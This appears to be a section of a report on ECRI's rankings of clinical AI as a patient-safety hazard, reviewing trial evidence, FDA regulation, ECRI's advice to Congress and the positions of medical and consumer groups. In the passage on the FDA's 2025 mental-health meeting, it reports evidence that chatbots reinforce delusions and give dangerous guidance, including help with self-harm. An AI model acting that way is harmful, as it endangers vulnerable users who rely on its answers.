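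Kopka, Wang and colleagues tested this last step in a randomised trial with 600 people in Germany (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025). Each participant read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada Health, a dedicated symptom checker, and chose again. Correct decisions rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada's advice but were essentially unchanged with ChatGPT's (54.8 to 54.2 percent).

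In this trial, participants decided about as well with ChatGPT as with no help. The data are from March 2024, and participants read a saved answer and could not ask follow-up questions as real users can, so the result may not hold for today's chatbots. Still, the trial shows why a model's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people decide with its help.

### AI in clinicians' hands

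When ECRI put AI in diagnosis first on its patient safety list, its main worry was the effect on clinicians. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* warned that they may rely too heavily on AI and lose some of their critical thinking, but gave no figures. Independent studies offer evidence for both the promise of AI in diagnosis and this worry.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool and others did not. The tool checked clinicians' notes in the background and interrupted only over serious problems. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. Patients did not clearly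 do better. Afterwards, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI staff helped write the study, so its findings warrant some caution. It is still relevant to ECRI's case because the tool ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI also offered in ChatGPT. The clinics had added local guidelines, tested the tool at length and left every decision to the clinician. If a similar model can be dangerous in one setting and useful in another, ECRI was right to put "misuse" in the title of its chatbot entry.

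The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening in Sweden, where a trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the completed results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports them alongside the trial's earlier findings. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent.

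Cancers appeared between screenings at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. A higher rate with AI would have made its extra detections less impressive. The result shows that AI was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it covered one AI system in one national programme.

ECRI's worry about reliance also has support, but from weaker studies. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so these figures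 show that radiologists can be misled but not how often it happens.

In Poland, endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their centres adopted AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. They may have lost some skill, but comparing two three-month periods can't rule out other causes.

ECRI's claim that AI systems can struggle with open-ended diagnostic reasoning fits the evidence less well. In a trial with 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on difficult written cases, while physicians scored 76 percent with access to it and 74 percent without. The model reasoned well in that trial, so the difficulty lay in how it and the physicians worked together.

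Sánchez concludes that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or limited studies, but points out that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit. The lack of strong evidence of harm is therefore not strong evidence of safety. ECRI's description of the subject as a "dilemma" fits this evidence better than the rank does.

### Models that change during the year

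ECRI published the chatbot ranking in January 2026, and developers have since released several new models, so the electrode answer may no longer be typical.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best model was right 74 percent of the time, and accuracy did not improve overall with newer versions. But those models are now old too. In another study, the more recent ChatGPT-5.5 gave exactly the right level of urgency in 77 percent of its answers about breathing problems, and an acceptable one in 89 percent. The two studies used different questions, so comparing their results can't show how much ChatGPT improved.

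The risk ECRI describes also depends on how carefully users check chatbots' answers. If chatbots make fewer mistakes, people will probably check them less, and the remaining mistakes may be more likely to go unnoticed. An annual warning about failing to check answers should stay relevant longer than a warning about one model's answer. ECRI could make its tests more useful by asking named models the same questions every year and publishing the results.

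### ECRI's attempt to count AI errors

On 25 August 2026, after AI had topped its lists three times, ECRI announced that it was extending its Problem Reporting Network, which dates from 1972, to AI. The network now has a specific route for reporting AI errors, malfunctions and near misses. Reporting is free, and ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. Scott Lucas, the ECRI vice president responsible for devices, said of AI that "we don't yet have a clear picture of its downstream impact". By November ECRI had begun to receive reports, its chief executive said at a conference covered by Health Data Management. He also mentioned an FDA contract to help develop ways of evaluating AI devices in use.

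ECRI's announcement came with a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. The table converts the survey's percentages into numbers of respondents. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence intervals that would apply if the respondents were a random sample.

| Answer | Share | People | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year | 31% | about 38 | 23–39% |
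| Unsure whether they had | 35% | about 43 | 27–43% |
| Reported that an AI error reached a patient or affected a care decision | 9% | about 11 | 5–15% |

The true uncertainty is larger, because ECRI doesn't explain how it found the respondents, and people who had seen an AI error may have been more likely to answer. The survey also doesn't directly test the chatbot ranking, since it covers AI in general and the tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

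These percentages count people, not AI outputs, so they aren't error rates either. Suppose one hospital's AI drafts 100,000 notes a year and another's drafts 100, and each gets ten wrong. The error rates are 0.01 percent and 10 percent, but a safety leader at either hospital would give the same answer to ECRI's question. The most worrying result may be that 43 people were unsure, since most of the people ECRI asked are responsible for monitoring errors.

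The reporting network can't produce an error rate either, because hospitals send in the problems they notice and nobody counts the times when the AI was right. Reports about AI will probably rise simply because ECRI has asked for them, and since ECRI draws on the network for its annual lists, that rise could help keep AI near the top. The reports are more useful for learning how a particular tool fails and warning other hospitals about it. To measure how often an AI scribe makes mistakes, a hospital would need to check a random sample of its notes against recordings of the consultations, then publish the number of errors and the number of notes checked.

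## Regulators, Congress and other voices on clinical AI safety

ECRI can warn hospitals about a product but has no power to make the developer change it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has legal authority over medical devices, but most of the chatbots covered by ECRI's top-ranked hazard for 2026 don't count as devices.

### What the FDA regulates

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, explains that the FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. Whether it does depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition. The table applies these rules to some typical products.

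| Product | Device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that looks for cancer in mammograms | Yes | Its maker intends it to help diagnose a disease |
| Clinic scheduling software | No | It gives administrative support |
| App that encourages exercise | No | It promotes a healthy lifestyle and isn't tied to a disease |
| Tool that suggests treatments to a doctor and shows its reasons | No, if it meets all the legal criteria | The doctor can review the basis for the advice |
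| General-purpose chatbot | Usually not | Its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment |

Anthropic's statement that it doesn't design or market Claude for making diagnoses is therefore both a warning to users and a description of the kind of intended use that keeps a product outside the FDA's authority. But wrong advice about where to place an electrode can lead to a burn whether or not the FDA regulates the product that gave it.

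Some AI tools built for hospitals are also outside the definition. In November 2024, Michael Schlosser of the hospital company HCA Healthcare told an FDA committee about a generative AI tool that helps nurses hand patients over between shifts. He said it was not a medical device, according to the minutes of the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024). If such a tool left out a drug allergy, the next nurse might not find out in time. ECRI's lists can include tools like this, which is one advantage over a regulator's records.

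By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing generative AI product from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which offers faster review but doesn't authorise sale.

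The FDA's system is also designed for devices that stay much the same after review, so it fits AI poorly. Since 2022, makers have been able to submit a plan for future changes along with a device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without a new application.

### Looser guidance in 2026

The FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and on decision-support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about patients. The Congressional Research Service called the FDA's approach in these updates "somewhat deregulatory".

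ECRI criticised the result in a statement to Congress in April 2026, warning that many wellness devices that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose fall outside FDA oversight, although they may look just like validated medical devices. On decision support, ECRI accepted that the guidance makes clearer which tools the FDA doesn't oversee, but objected that it sets no enforceable requirement for transparency. It also opposed exempting more tools that give a single recommendation, which a doctor can accept without having to choose between options.

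AI had topped ECRI's technology hazards list for 2025 before these updates. Any effect that ranking had on the FDA's guidance wasn't enough to make it stricter.

### The FDA's own work on AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members wanted makers to propose a monitoring plan before a device goes on sale. They also wanted automated checks, once the device is in use, for false output and for drift, which happens when the data a device handles come to differ from its training data. They discussed tracking how often clinicians correct a device's errors. Much like ECRI, the committee considered training users important but not necessarily enough to make a device safe.

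Members also wanted performance data to get back to community hospitals, perhaps through "registries or nonprofit frameworks". ECRI would fit that description, as would other organisations. At the same meeting, the American College of Radiology described its Assess-AI programme, which compares an AI tool's performance at each site with national benchmarks and was then collecting data from 15 pilot sites.

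On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real world performance of AI enabled medical devices* (2025) lists the topics, including monitoring tools, triggers for reassessing a device and how people interact with AI, and notes that the request was not new guidance. The FDA (2025) wrote that it was building on the November 2024 meeting. The meeting came before AI first topped an ECRI list, in December 2024, though AI had ranked fifth on the previous list.

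The committee's second meeting, on 6 November 2025, was about mental health devices that use generative AI. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Members considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. They thought it could improve access to care, but worried that it would miss signs of self-harm or give unsafe advice. They saw much greater risk in letting people buy it without a prescription and use it to diagnose themselves.

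Members of the public raised general-purpose chatbots anyway. More than two months before ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first, academics William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that such models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance, including help with self-harm. The FDA's summary describes 16 public presentations, none from ECRI.

The FDA's most ambitious document so far, a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices, came out on 18 August 2026. It contains 26 questions on topics including risk, monitoring and AI agents. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stressed that it was neither draft nor final guidance. As Covington's *FDA releases highly anticipated discussion paper* (2026) explains, the FDA paper proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs the user towards an action (or whether it takes the action itself) and by what could happen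 if someone relies on a wrong output.

For example, software that lists articles about a drug would rank low on the first measure, and software that changes a patient's dose would rank high on both. The second measure resembles ECRI's severity factor. But the FDA's two measures leave out public profile, so newspaper coverage would not raise a device's risk rating.

The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

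The FDA didn't mention ECRI or its lists in its summaries of the two meetings, its minutes of the first day in 2024 or its notice of the 2025 request. An official could have read the lists without citing them. But the FDA, ECRI, radiologists and academics were working on the same problems at about the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show that ECRI influenced the FDA.

### ECRI's advice to Congress

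The health subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on public health bills on 15 April 2026. ECRI submitted a written statement, at the subcommittee's invitation, about the proposed Digital Health Screeners Act and the regulation of digital health tools. It asked lawmakers to:

- create a public classification that separates clinically validated devices from wellness products
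- extend oversight to the risks of inaccurate readings, as well as physical and electrical hazards
- require enforceable transparency for every decision-support tool used in clinical care
- require makers to validate devices across different demographic groups

In its account of the statement, ECRI concentrates on wearables and decision support and does not mention chatbots or its annual lists. The invitation is therefore better evidence of ECRI's standing as a patient safety organisation than of any influence its rankings had.

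The subcommittee included the statement in the hearing's record, which doesn't imply agreement. No public response from a member of Congress has turned up. AI was only a small part of the agenda. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Healthier America"* (2026) lists bills on tick-borne disease and dementia training, among others.

Lawmakers also heard a more favourable view of wearables. René Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents the technology industry, testified that the Digital Health Screeners Act "addresses a real and growing gap". *Testimony of René Quashie* (Quashie, 2026) describes wearables as tools that already help detect health risks. ECRI was more concerned that doctors and patients would trust unvalidated readings.

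Congress had already used the FDA's 2026 funding law to give the agency 90 days to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices after deployment. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs. The Congressional Research Service discusses both the reporting requirement and the recommendation but doesn't mention ECRI.

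### The FDA contract

On 18 November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a framework for evaluating AI-enabled devices in real-world use. At the HLTH conference in Las Vegas, he said ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which would measure how devices perform over time.

He did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals. Health Data Management attributed the details to his remarks and cited no FDA announcement of the contract. The FDA's public pages on real-world performance show that the agency is interested in the subject, but they do not confirm the contract. Federal spending records may eventually show the contract's value.

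If the contract is as Schabacker described it, the FDA trusts ECRI to do technical work on evaluating devices, which ECRI has done for decades. That doesn't mean the FDA agrees with ECRI's rankings. The strength of the endorsement would be easier to judge if the FDA or ECRI said whether other organisations had competed for the contract.

The FDA isn't a device maker, so the contract doesn't obviously break ECRI's conflict-of-interest rules, but it could create a different conflict. In April ECRI criticised the FDA's guidance in front of Congress, and that may be harder when the FDA is a client. ECRI might also sell hospitals advice on how to use a framework it helped write. These are reasons for ECRI to publish the contract's terms, including any limits on what it can say about the results, but they are not evidence that its judgment has changed.

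The work could be more useful than another ranking, because a framework that follows devices across hospitals could produce error rates, which the Problem Reporting Network can't. It would still leave out most general-purpose chatbots, because the contract is for AI-enabled devices.

### Consumer advocates, hospitals and doctors

Several other organisations want many of the same safeguards as ECRI but disagree about who should be responsible for them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants the strictest rules. In *Testimony before the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health*, Steinbrook (2024) urged the FDA to presume that generative AI devices belong in Class III, its highest-risk category, or to create a tougher approval system for those that don't. He also wanted criminal prosecution of companies that knowingly conceal serious harms.

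A year later, in *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, his colleague Michael Abrams called for large randomised trials of AI therapy devices. He also argued that Congress should pay directly for the FDA staff who review these devices, because relying on fees from device makers risks "industry capture". Public Citizen and ECRI are both wary of industry money. Both also cite pulse oximeters, which can be less accurate in people with dark skin, as a reason to test devices on diverse groups. But ECRI's four recommendations to Congress don't include prosecutions or a presumption of high risk.

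The American Hospital Association (AHA) represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, which would have to do much of the monitoring of AI devices. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked the FDA to set monitoring standards for vendors, with the heaviest requirements for the riskiest devices. It argued that hospitals often can't find flaws in a "black box" system, and that rural hospitals may lack the staff to try. It also pointed out that the FDA's form for reporting device problems has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for problems specific to AI, such as a difference between the training data and the patients a device is now used on.

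The AHA and ECRI differ most clearly on decision-support tools. The AHA asked the FDA to confirm that its monitoring standards won't apply to these tools, partly because hospitals may build one to solve a single problem and use it for only six months. ECRI wants enforceable transparency rules for all of them. A law could satisfy both by requiring makers to disclose how a tool works without requiring hospitals to monitor it, but the AHA was asking for fewer obligations and ECRI for more. Less than four months after the letter, the AHA published its digest of ECRI's advice on AI in diagnosis, which suggests that it prefers such advice to be voluntary.

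The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, is mainly concerned with who pays when AI harms a patient. Its framework, released in late October 2026, divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported that the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that can shift the cost of a claim from one party to another. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarised the AMA's reasoning that doctors can't be the last defence against harm when so much of an AI system is outside their control.

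In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wanted AI companies to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limits, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). In an Alabama case over a death, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its software licence left final decisions to doctors.

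ECRI partly agrees with the AMA about the limits of human checking. At HLTH, Schabacker said a hospital can require a clinician to look at an X-ray after the AI has read it, but a quick glance doesn't show how often clinicians catch serious errors. ECRI's advice on chatbots still depends on users checking the answers. The AMA's proposal probably wouldn't help a doctor who didn't check them, because it protects the intended use of a product and ECRI's chatbot entry is about misuse.

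ECRI and the AMA are closer on transparency. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy of working with regulators, developers and medical societies on standards for explaining and validating decision-support tools. ECRI goes further and asks Congress for enforceable requirements.

Device makers are more resistant to new obligations. Bettelheim reported that their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Health care providers, however, argued in their comments to the FDA that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

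The AHA's letter and both Public Citizen testimonies make their case without citing ECRI's rankings, and Bettelheim's report on the AMA's policy doesn't mention ECRI.

The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, which gives it more direct power over them than any of these groups has. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, monitoring and the confidential reporting of AI safety events, all of which ECRI also recommends. But it is voluntary, unlike the Joint Commission's 2013 goal on alarms.
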